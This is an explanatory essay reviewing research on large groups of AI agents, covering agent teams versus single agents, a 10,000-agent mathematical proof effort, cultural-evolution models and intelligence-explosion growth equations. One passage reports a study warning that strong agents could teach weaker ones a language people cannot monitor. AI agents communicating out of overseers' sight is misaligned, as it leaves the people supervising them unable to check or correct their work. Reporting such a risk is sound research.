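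The group was clearly faster than the single agent, but by a factor far smaller than the number of agents. When the researchers checked after 30 minutes, the group of 128 had passed 30% of pandoc's tests, though only about 60 of its agents had started by then. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours, so the group reached that level at least four times as fast.

All runs ended after six hours, so it is unclear whether the single agent would have reached 55% in a week. More time might not have been enough without prompting, because a lone agent rarely kept working for even six hours. Zhan and colleagues therefore used automatic messages to prompt it to find new work whenever it stopped. Agents in the groups received a similar message after ten idle minutes.

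In another experiment on ProgramBench, teams scored higher than a single agent but took longer. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) used teams of four or five workers, also running on Sol. Teams on a blocking schedule took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent. Speed therefore can't explain the higher scores, but extra work could, since the teams made at least twice as many tool calls. The gains were largest on the easy tasks, the opposite of what one would expect if teams mainly made more problems solvable.

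### The same tokens in one long run

A single agent can use a team's entire token budget if it has enough time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team on the same token budget, using a 120-billion-parameter model that they had trained to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. They share files and a message board, and training rewards all of them for the company's result.

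A group of eight specialists raised the score on a set of olympiad-level proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. The average gain over 16 benchmarks was 3.6 percentage points, and the group did not help with coding. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think until it had used as many tokens as the group, it achieved about four fifths of the gain but took roughly three times as long, by calculated waiting time. Using a selector to choose among eight separate attempts scored about as well as the group but took nearly twice as long.

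Most of the company's advantage therefore came from using additional computing in parallel. The fifth that the single agent did not recover is worth less than one point, if the average gain of 3.6 points is a guide. Even that may overstate the company's advantage, because the researchers had trained this model to work in groups and not to work alone for long periods. Training seems to matter a great deal here. Two other models, including one built on the same base model, scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when they worked in the same kind of company.

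### Teams that passed a single agent's limit

The best evidence that teams can solve harder problems comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. The teams in its main experiments have three to five copies of one model, which makes them much smaller than the swarms that developers now run. The copies have no assigned roles. Each one claims a numbered slot, declares an approach that no other copy has claimed, and posts its findings, with evidence, to a shared log. It may adopt another copy's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it should then keep at least one variation of its own.

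Park and colleagues first tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls. Each game has six to ten levels. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a limited number of moves per level. On average over 25 games, a team of three cleared all levels in 4.6% of its attempts, about as often as at least one of 13 independent agents did. A team of five did so in 8.0% of its attempts, a rate that would take 33 independent agents to match.

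These averages hide a large difference in which games the agents solved. The figures for 33 agents in the table below are calculated from the number of successes in 64 solo attempts at each game.

| Game | One agent | Any of 5 independent agents | Any of 33 independent agents | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 9% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 2% | 8% | 52% | 20% |
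| SB26 | 2% | 8% | 52% | 15% |
| The other 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 25 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The 33 independent agents match the team's average because they do better than the team on AR25 and SB26, where their figures rest on a single success in 64 attempts. With one fewer success, it would have taken all 64 agents to match the team. The finding that a team performs as well as 6.6 times as many independent agents is therefore fragile.

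The result on LP85 is much firmer. No solo agent solved the game in 64 attempts, while the team of five solved it in 13 of 20. A solo agent might still have a small chance of success, but 64 failures put that chance at no more than about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at 4.6%, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time.

Communication also improved the performance of individual agents. ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency by comparing the number of moves an agent needs with the number people need. Agents working alone averaged 3.8%, while members of a team of five averaged 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents.

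The other tasks ran much longer. In one of them, agents write a program that packs irregular pieces made of squares into a rectangle with as little wasted space as possible. A score of 1 would mean no wasted space. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so each group had 180 agent-hours in total. The best team's program scored 0.945 and the best single agent's scored 0.883.

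Twelve single agents then ran for up to 72 hours. The best one reached only 0.891, or 0.893 with the stronger model Claude Opus 4.6. A team of three working for three hours uses nine agent-hours, so a single agent with 72 hours should have caught up if the team had only been faster.

Luck still plays a large part, because Park and colleagues compared the best run in each condition. Two teams of four Sonnet agents also had up to 72 hours. The better team reached 0.910, which is lower than the best of the 20 short runs but higher than the best single agent, even though the single-agent result came from a larger number of long runs.

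In the third task, agents had to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four independent copies reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. The independent copies were ahead for about the first hour, then levelled off between roughly 3,000 and 5,000 bytes. The team passed the human solution after about 20 hours and continued to improve.

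According to the records, the agents built on each other's work. In the packing task, one agent suggested placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible, but its own version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, made it faster and tried every orientation of each piece. A third agent also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle. The strongest single agent had also tried the first idea but didn't get as far, so the team's advantage came from developing it.

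### What sharing progress explains

Park and colleagues use a simple model to explain these results. A task consists of m steps, and a verifier confirms when an agent has completed one. Let X be the time an agent takes for a step. Independent agents each have to complete the whole sequence, so the group finishes when its fastest member does:

time without sharing = the smallest, over all agents, of (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_m)

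If the agents share each confirmed step, all of them continue from the same point, and the group needs only its fastest agent at each step:

time with sharing = (smallest X₁) + (smallest X₂) + … + (smallest X_m)

The second time can never be longer than the first. Suppose there are ten steps, each step takes an agent one hour on average, and the chance of completing a step in the next minute is the same however long the agent has been trying. The chances of finishing are then as follows.

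| | Within 4 hours | Within 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.8% | 99.5% |
| Five independent agents | 4% | almost 100% |
| Five agents that share each step | 99.5% | almost 100% |

In this model, communication only makes the team faster. A single agent with five times as long does exactly as well as the team. With a four-hour deadline, the team succeeds more often because single agents hardly ever finish in time.

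In the model, communication also saves no time if agents can check their work only at the end, because there is then just one step and the two formulas give the same time. Park and colleagues found something close to this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks often give incomplete feedback along the way. A single agent solved 52.5% of the tasks and a team of two solved 60.7%, but two independent agents solved 62.4% between them. The comparison slightly favours the independent agents, because a task counts as solved if either of their results passes the benchmark's final check, while the team submits only one result.

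Sharing also helps less when agents repeat each other's work. If the five agents in the example think so alike that they search only as fast as two independent agents, sharing cuts the average time from ten hours to five, instead of to two.

To test whether more time would be enough, Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves on LP85 and SB26. On SB26, it never solved the last level, while the team of five solved it in 15% of attempts and five independent agents in about 8%. On LP85, its success rate peaked at 10%, compared with 65% for the team at the end of the game. The simple model predicts equal results, so something other than a shortage of moves held the single agent back. The team also needed enough moves, since five agents sharing one agent's usual number did worse than that agent on both games.

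### Stuck agents and full contexts

A single agent may stop improving because the model is not good enough or because of what has built up in its context. After many hours, the context contains old attempts and a settled view of the problem, which can keep the agent trying similar approaches. If the context is the cause, restarting the agent with a fresh one could help as much as adding more agents.

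*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) supports the second explanation. In its experiments, four agents worked in parallel on long optimisation tasks. Their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's on AHC014, a programming contest problem, but they did no better than a single agent at training a small language model. On AHC014, they improved by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. Agents that could communicate were 13% ahead of those that could not on one task and slightly behind on AHC014, and their progress still levelled off.

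When a communicating team continued its sessions for 30 more proposals per agent, its result improved by only 1.4%. On the one task where the parallel agents had kept improving, a team whose agents periodically forgot their sessions finished 15% above them. So a plateau that looks like the group's limit can come from its members' sessions instead.

This leaves a gap in the evidence that teams can solve harder problems. Park and colleagues compared their teams with independent agents, which start with no findings from earlier attempts, and with one agent in a longer run. A stricter comparison would use a relay, in which one agent works until it stops improving, then a fresh copy reads its log and continues. A relay of five has the same number of contexts as a team of five and passes on the same kind of findings. If the relay solved LP85, the team's advantage on that problem would be only speed.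 If it failed, working at the same time would have to matter in some way, such as by having several approaches underway when one agent makes a breakthrough.

A better model can also make the question irrelevant for a particular task. Park and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because it fails most of the games, and its copies left most of the 25 games unsolved whether or not they communicated. The researchers note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark.

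### One team of a hundred or ten teams of ten

Several small teams can do better than one large team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* compared ways of dividing 100 agents, all running a model with 27 billion parameters. The tasks included writing formal proofs and fast programs for graphics chips, and software could score every result. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that setup.

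Agents working independently get low results on average, and picking the best of 100 only partly makes up for this. A large team does better on average but produces only one result, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several. If the 100 agents are split into ten teams of ten, and the teams' results follow a normal distribution, the best result will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the teams' average. A single team of 100 would have to beat the average team of ten by that much to match it.

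At equal cost, the ten small teams also beat a frontier model, but only on half the tasks, so even a good arrangement of 100 weak agents is an unreliable substitute for a stronger model.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem used about ten times as many agents as the largest Agensh group. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI claims to have proved that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force. Such a proof would settle the problem, because the official statement allows a solution of this kind.

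On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Agents could exchange messages only within their group. Some of the groups working on Navier–Stokes tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question by showing that the flow of a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no external force.

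OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the new result and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. During the run, it also replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents had started.

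The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about three messages an hour. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Software can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so a successful check is strong evidence that the argument has no gaps. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the official problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* treated the solution as possible rather than settled. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

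Credit is also disputed. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours, which it later traced to the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. They had solved a version of the problem with an external force and no viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that version first. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

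### Were 10,000 agents necessary?

OpenAI has no comparable run with fewer agents. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem required 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried it because running thousands of agents is so expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, and gave most of the credit to the model.

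Brown estimated the percentage rather than measuring it, and it doesn't mean that one agent would have achieved 90% of the result. A proof may require both a model that can find each step and enough agents to find all the steps in four days. His view is compatible with the idea that fewer agents using the same model would have solved the problem more slowly.

The run can't separate these effects because, as the effort on Navier–Stokes grew, OpenAI also improved the model, supplied the result for fluids without viscosity and passed insights between groups. Any of these changes could have made the difference. The closest thing to a smaller run is the group of nearly 100 agents, about 1% as many, which solved an open problem, but a different one from OpenAI's list of "easier" problems.

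A large number of agents can also be spread over separate problems. The groups then don't need to coordinate, and twice as many groups can attempt twice as many problems. But the attempts on the other problems used 170 billion of the project's 300 billion output tokens, and the only solution OpenAI announced from them was for fluids without viscosity. Trying several problems helped because nobody knew in advance which one the model could solve, and OpenAI moved its agents once that became clearer.

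### When speed turns into reach

In practice, a single agent often can't have unlimited time. One agent producing 100 tokens per second continuously would need about 41 years to write the 130 billion tokens used in the Navier–Stokes work. Many of those tokens were probably redundant, but even 1% of them would take about five months. Under a deadline, including a time limit set by an experimenter, a group that only works faster can therefore solve problems that a single agent could not solve in time.

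A single agent's limited context can have the same effect even without a deadline. Letting the agent discard old material removes part of a group's advantage, as in Moonshot's tests on BrowseComp. On long research tasks, a series of fresh sessions that each pass notes to the next might remove more of it, but would still take longer than agents working in parallel.

Working faster also lets a group solve harder problems when one result makes the next one possible. OpenAI's agents had the proof for fluids without viscosity after about 50 hours, and the groups that went on to solve Navier–Stokes started from it. If the smaller problem had taken a year, OpenAI might have given up on the larger one or never moved its agents to it. The digit-recognition team also depended on earlier results. One of its agents made the final program by combining the newest scoring layer with a design that had already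 fallen behind the leading version, which was possible only because both parts existed while the team was still working.

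## Do larger populations of AI agents invent more?

Each agent in the digit-recognition team could start from what the others had found. People have done the same for centuries with tools, farming methods and mathematics. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) calls this cumulative culture, the build-up of learned information over many generations. Economists and anthropologists have long disagreed about how much more cumulative culture a larger population produces.

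### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer set out the simplest case for large populations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). An idea takes the same effort to find whether ten people use it or ten million, and all of them can use it at once. If every person has the same chance of finding an idea, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

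growth rate of technology = g × N

Here g is a constant, and the formula amounts to assuming λ = 1. Kremer also assumes that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250.

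Kremer found that estimates of world population roughly follow this pattern until growth slowed in the second half of the twentieth century. He also compared five regions that lost contact with each other when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The population of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. The probability of five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120, but they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

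In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply a broader version of this argument to AI. They point out that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and that language let knowledge accumulate without anyone reconstructing all of it. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They do not estimate how much an additional agent contributes, and they give as much weight to institutions (shared roles and rules) as to the agents themselves.

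The experimental evidence that Evans and his co-authors cite is about single models. They report that when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason about a hard problem, the models produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that amplifying this debate showed that it contributes to accuracy. A single instance may therefore already have some of the variety that a human group gets from its members. If so, adding an instance could help less than adding a person does.

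### Henrich's model of skill

In Kremer's model, nobody ever forgets an idea. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich dropped that assumption in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation of his model, N learners try to imitate the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, the loss in copying. The learners' results vary, with a spread of β, so a few may surpass the person they imitate. The next generation then imitates the best of them. Henrich gives the results a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail at the top than at the bottom, and the average skill changes in each generation by

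change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what copying loses. The second is how far the best of N results lies above the typical one, and it grows with the logarithm of N. Skill increases only if the second term is larger, which requires a population above

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

At α/β = 5, this threshold is about 83 people. A smaller population gradually loses its skill, even though every learner imitates the most skilled person available. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have stopped making bone tools and some other complex equipment after rising seas cut them off from the mainland.

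Henrich wrote about people learning crafts, so applying his formula to copies of an AI model is an extrapolation. Copies with the same weights tend to try similar things, so the spread of their results may be smaller than that of an equally skilled human group. The following table shows the effect of halving the spread while keeping the loss in copying the same.

| Population | Change per generation, α = 5 and β = 1 | Change per generation, α = 5 and β = 0.5 |
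|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| 83 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −1.3 |
| 12,400 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | +9.4 | +2.2 |

Halving the spread roughly squares the threshold, raising it from about 83 to about 12,400. On these assumptions, 1,000 copies would lose skill, while 100 agents that varied more would gain it. Making copies differ could therefore help more than greatly increasing their number.

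The thresholds depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the results followed a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, very good results would be rarer, and the threshold of 83 would rise to about 2,100. The figure of 12,400 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many copies a developer needs.

### How much do AI agents lose in copying?

The loss α may be much smaller for AI agents than for people, because an agent can copy a program exactly, while an apprentice has to work out a toolmaker's movements by watching. If copying loses nothing, the threshold disappears and even a small group improves. The gain per generation still grows slowly with the number of agents. With β = 1, it is 5.2 for 100 agents and 9.8 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many agents less than doubles it. Halving the length of a generation, for example with a faster model, would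 double the rate of improvement over time.

Copying a file doesn't guarantee that the next agent can use or improve it. In Anthropic's compiler project, new features and fixes often broke functions that already worked, even though every agent had the complete code. AI agents are more likely to lose knowledge in this way, or because an agent can't fit everything the group has learned into its context.

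In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents developed new languages for communicating with each other. Only sufficiently strong models could do this, but weaker models could learn some of the languages. A population may therefore need only a few members capable of an invention, as long as the rest can learn it. *GlossoGen* also warns that a few strong agents could teach a large population of weaker ones a language that people can't monitor.

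In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave agents no memory from one turn to the next and a shared store whose contents decayed, so the agents could preserve information only by reading and rewriting it. Without being told to, the agents cooperated. They also developed ways to manage the store and produced texts that stayed coherent for longer than the decay alone would have allowed, so repeated copying can evidently offset some loss. This doesn't establish that the agents became more skilled, because texts can stay coherent without getting better.

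### Experiments with people

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people played a computer game in which they saw how to make a simple object, an arrowhead, and a complicated one, a fishing net. They then made their own versions over several rounds and could learn from each other's results. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both kinds of object in use. Henrich's model predicts this, but a group of 16 is far below the thresholds in his formula for α/β = 5, and the experiment lasted a single session rather than generations.

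A later experiment on paper planes found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues arranged 543 people in chains, where each person could study the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. People who saw more planes had access to better designs, but flight distance increased over the generations only when each person saw one earlier maker's planes. The researchers suggest that the larger selection overloaded working memory, so people copied the best design less reliably. AI agents can hold far more text in their context than people can keep in mind, but thousands of agents can easily produce more than any one of them can read.

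How a group is connected can matter as much as its size. For *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Robert Boyd had people combine ingredients into remedies. People could develop remedies along more than one line, and the best remedies combined results from different lines. In fully connected groups, everyone soon copied the most successful player and the variety disappeared. Partly connected groups of the same size kept several lines going, and some of them found complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

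That outcome differs from that of the map-search experiment with 16 people, in which groups with shorter paths between members earned more. In a search for a single peak, one member's good position immediately helps everybody. In the remedy game, a group that drops the second line of development loses the ingredients for the best combinations. The remedy game is probably the better comparison for research that builds on earlier results.

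### The dispute over the historical evidence

Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Their first objection was that Henrich's model and a related one link population size to skill only under implausible conditions. The models assume that learners can identify and imitate the most skilled person in the population, but in many societies children learn mainly from their parents, and a child who imitates one parent gains nothing from a larger population.

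Their second objection is that the predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Several studies of hunter-gatherers, for instance, had found no link between population size and the complexity of tools. But in 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that the larger societies had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex tools.

Henrich, Boyd, Derex and others replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people learn first from their parents and then also from more skilled members of the community, and that the relevant number is how many people are in contact with each other rather than how many live in one place. This makes the theory harder to test on the past, because archaeologists can only roughly estimate how many people lived in a region and have even less evidence of who learned from whom. The historical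 record therefore gives no reliable figure for how much an additional person adds.

The first objection has less force for AI agents, because a developer can easily put them in contact by letting every copy read every result in a shared folder. Identifying the best result is harder unless the group has a verifier. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found this difficulty in agents that worked on machine-learning problems. The agents tried more unusual solutions than people who had won medals on the same tasks, but those solutions had less effect on the results. The agents switched to a different approach after only 6.5% of 92 very original attempts that achieved little, compared with 16.4% of attempts that achieved a lot. They evidently could not reliably tell a promising new idea from a dead end, and in Henrich's model variety is useful only to learners who can.

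### Language models in an alchemy game

The first experiments on cumulative invention with language models used a computer game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to make new elements, which they can combine again. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that the game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible combinations, of which 3,452 work. A random pair succeeds about 1.3% of the time. Players need to guess which combinations make sense, and they can't try most of them until they have made the ingredients.

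In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti and colleagues (2024) had language models play the game alone and in groups that shared information. As in Derex and Boyd's experiment, the way players were connected affected the results. Groups whose connections changed during the game found more than groups in which everyone was always connected to everyone else. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the study focused on connections rather than the number of players.

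Invention is easier to measure in the game than in research papers because it is always clear whether two discoveries are the same. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) counts the elements that at least one agent in a group has found, so if ten agents all discover steam, that counts as one discovery. This is like coverage, except that the agents need earlier discoveries to reach later ones. The count cannot exceed 720, so a very large group would run out of elements to discover. The agents in this study also imitate human decisions instead of playing as well as they can.

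### Talking and inheriting in SwarmWorld

In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT created a larger test called SwarmWorld, in which 200 agents with no assigned roles live on a grid of 72 by 54 squares. The agents gather materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed, build devices, and write programs to control them. The devices are meant to help the environment withstand drought, pollution and storms. Once the agents have built a village, the experimenters remove all the agents, and a simulator measures how well the devices keep working through a series of disasters.

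The Vietnamese news site Soha describes four conditions, which separate communicating from inheriting other agents' work:

| Condition | Agents share a world | They can copy each other's control programs | They can talk, teach and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | yes | yes | yes |
| No communication | yes | yes | no |
| No explicit culture | yes | no | no |
| Independent search | no | no | no |

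In the second condition, an agent can still develop another agent's technology without communicating, by examining a device left behind, copying its program and changing it. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in its own device to compare the two. *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by the research institute Envisioning, adds that most reuse began with agents observing existing devices rather than communicating.

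In the disaster test, the shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446 on average. For independent search, the researchers placed 100 agents in 100 separate worlds and took the best result on each measure, which gave 0.0356. The shared world was about 25% better even though its agents could neither talk nor copy programs. They could see that a resource had run low or that a new machine had appeared, and all the agents' devices operated in the same place.

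Some of this lead could come from the number of builders, since the shared world contains what 200 agents built and the best separate world contains the work of one. Comparing the shared world with the combined devices of 200 isolated agents would help show whether it did better because its devices complemented each other or simply because it had more of them.

According to Envisioning, explicit culture increased collaboration, but its effect on how well the devices worked depended on the measure and the length of time. Independent search remained competitive at finding the best device. The paper, as quoted by Downes (2026), calls the overall result "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which appears when a group has to build and maintain many technologies together.

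Nobody assigned the mature society a structure, but it also developed one like the partly connected groups in the remedy game. Agents and devices formed separate neighbourhoods, with a few local hubs and some links between neighbourhoods. Some agents explored widely while others stayed near the devices to build and maintain them, and agents changed roles as needed. The experiment did not impose other networks for comparison, so it's unclear whether this one helped the agents invent more.

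### The papers of 936 AI scientists

SwarmWorld's simulator determines what counts as a working invention, but in real research someone has to judge whether a result is new. Between August and November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers on the platform alphaXiv. The laboratories chose the models, broad themes and budgets, and each agent usually carried out one study from start to finish. The agents created 229 chat rooms, exchanged about 9,500 messages in them, and shared criticism, code and methods.

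According to Times Higher Education, 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of recent papers by people. At those rates, about 445 agent papers would include as many original ones as 100 human papers. The gap in the number of distinct ideas could be larger or smaller.

Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human papers without knowing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10:

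| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions that fit the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The judges saw only a small difference in novelty, although the human papers were more than four times as likely to introduce something new. An average score can hide such a gap, because a competent variation on a familiar test may still get a decent mark.

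The high scores for rigour also need caution, because a carefully written paper can describe a faulty experiment. The researchers found that reviewers who read only the manuscripts missed errors in the code. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that important criticisms led to a check of the code and data in 156 cases, and that the check reversed the main conclusion in 77 of them. Because these papers had already drawn an important objection, the share of wrong conclusions among all 936 papers is probably lower than half, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a score of 9 for rigour.

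The community did have ways to correct itself. Agents publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and reported negative results about as often as positive ones. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal in which agents ran each paper's code, which revealed flaws that reviews of the text had missed. In terms of Henrich's model, such checks help a group identify the work worth copying, but they don't by themselves increase the variety of what the agents try.

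Without human direction, the agents kept to familiar tests and concentrated on small models with public weights. Budgets may explain part of this, since small models are cheap to study. Another possible reason is that copies of a model tend to have the same first idea. But the laboratories chose their own models, and the papers still clustered even though the agents were not all copies of one model.

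Because the study compared agents with people rather than with agents that worked alone, it can't show whether belonging to a community made the agents more or less original. Comparing papers from the first and last weeks would give some evidence of whether ideas accumulated, provided that the models and budgets stayed the same. Soha reports that the agents preferred to cite work from their own group, but agents can cite a paper without extending its results. The experiment also covered only research done on computers, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

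### Tests that vary the number of agents

None of these experiments with AI agents reports how invention changed as the population grew. Nisioti and colleagues compared isolated agents with agents connected in different ways. SwarmWorld mainly varied what agents could share, and its independent baseline changed sharing and the number of agents in each world at once. The 936 scientists formed a single community.

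A result from one population size is compatible with very different predictions for a larger one. Suppose a group of 200 agents steadily improves its technology, and a developer increases it to 2,000:

| Assumption | Rate of progress with 2,000 agents, compared with 200 |
|---|---|
| Kremer: every agent adds equally | 10 times |
| Henrich, α/β = 5 | 3.6 times |
| Henrich, nothing lost in copying | 1.4 times |

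The factor in the second row is larger because the increase starts from a low base. With α/β = 5, 200 agents are not far above the threshold and progress very slowly. The larger factor doesn't mean that losing knowledge is good for a group. SwarmWorld's agents did accumulate technology, which suggests that 200 were enough for that task, but this doesn't show which of the three rows applies.

The Agensh experiment, in which agents rebuilt existing programs, comes closer to a test because it varied the number of agents adding to shared work. On the document converter pandoc, each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points from there to 1,024, so growth was slower than logarithmic at the upper end. But the runs were short and the agents could check their version against a finished program, whereas people who invent something new have no finished version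 to consult and may build on their invention for years.

The number of agents may also matter less than the conditions they work in. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language-model agents in an artificial world, concludes that cumulative development doesn't follow from scale, intelligence or creativity alone. It occurred when environmental pressure, limits on each agent's memory and lasting shared objects reinforced each other. Under other conditions, the populations collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. On this account, adding agents to a group without a usable shared record would mostly produce more attempts that start from scratch.

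Larger groups can even behave in qualitatively different ways from smaller ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) varied the number of interacting agents, though to study biases rather than inventions. Interaction strengthened some individual biases, created new ones and sometimes reversed the agents' individual preferences, and these effects did not change in proportion to group size. If a preference for familiar research topics behaves the same way, a community of 10,000 agents could be more or less conventional than one of 936, and we could not tell which from the smaller community's papers.

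## How far would millions of AI researchers speed up research?

In Kremer's model, every additional person speeds up progress equally, and new ideas are as easy to find after a million discoveries as after ten. Most forecasts of AI-driven research use a later equation that drops both assumptions. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 in a model of the whole economy.

### Crowding and harder ideas

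Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the equation. Written for the growth rate, it is

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The parallelization exponent λ, here at most 1, describes crowding among researchers working at the same time. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easier ones.

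Crowding and the growing difficulty of finding ideas both make additional research look less productive, so they are easy to confuse. Crowding depends on how many people work at once, whereas ideas would become harder to find even for a lone researcher. Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1 and technology grows by 10% a year. If the number of researchers quadruples overnight, crowding means that growth only doubles, to 20% a year. Growth then slows as ideas become harder to find, and by the time A has doubled, it is back at 10%, even though the number of researchers hasn't fallen.

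Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers C, and A measures how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so L = C × A and the equation becomes

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. Crowding alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, since λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 still produces one. Progress can also slow down without crowding, as it does when λ = 1 and β = 1.2.

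Ord says this model describes a "labour explosion", because it adds researchers without making any of them smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

### What human research reveals about λ

Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed far more research to keep progressing at the same pace.

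Such evidence reveals little about λ. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows by 4% a year and its technology by a steady 2%. For growth to stay steady, the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), so 4 × λ must equal 2 × β. The values λ = 1 and β = 2 fit these growth rates, and so do λ = 0.5 and β = 1, because steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β. To find λ itself, economists would need cases in which the number of researchers changed sharply before the technology did. Similarly, the data on AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) identify λ only jointly with other parameters.

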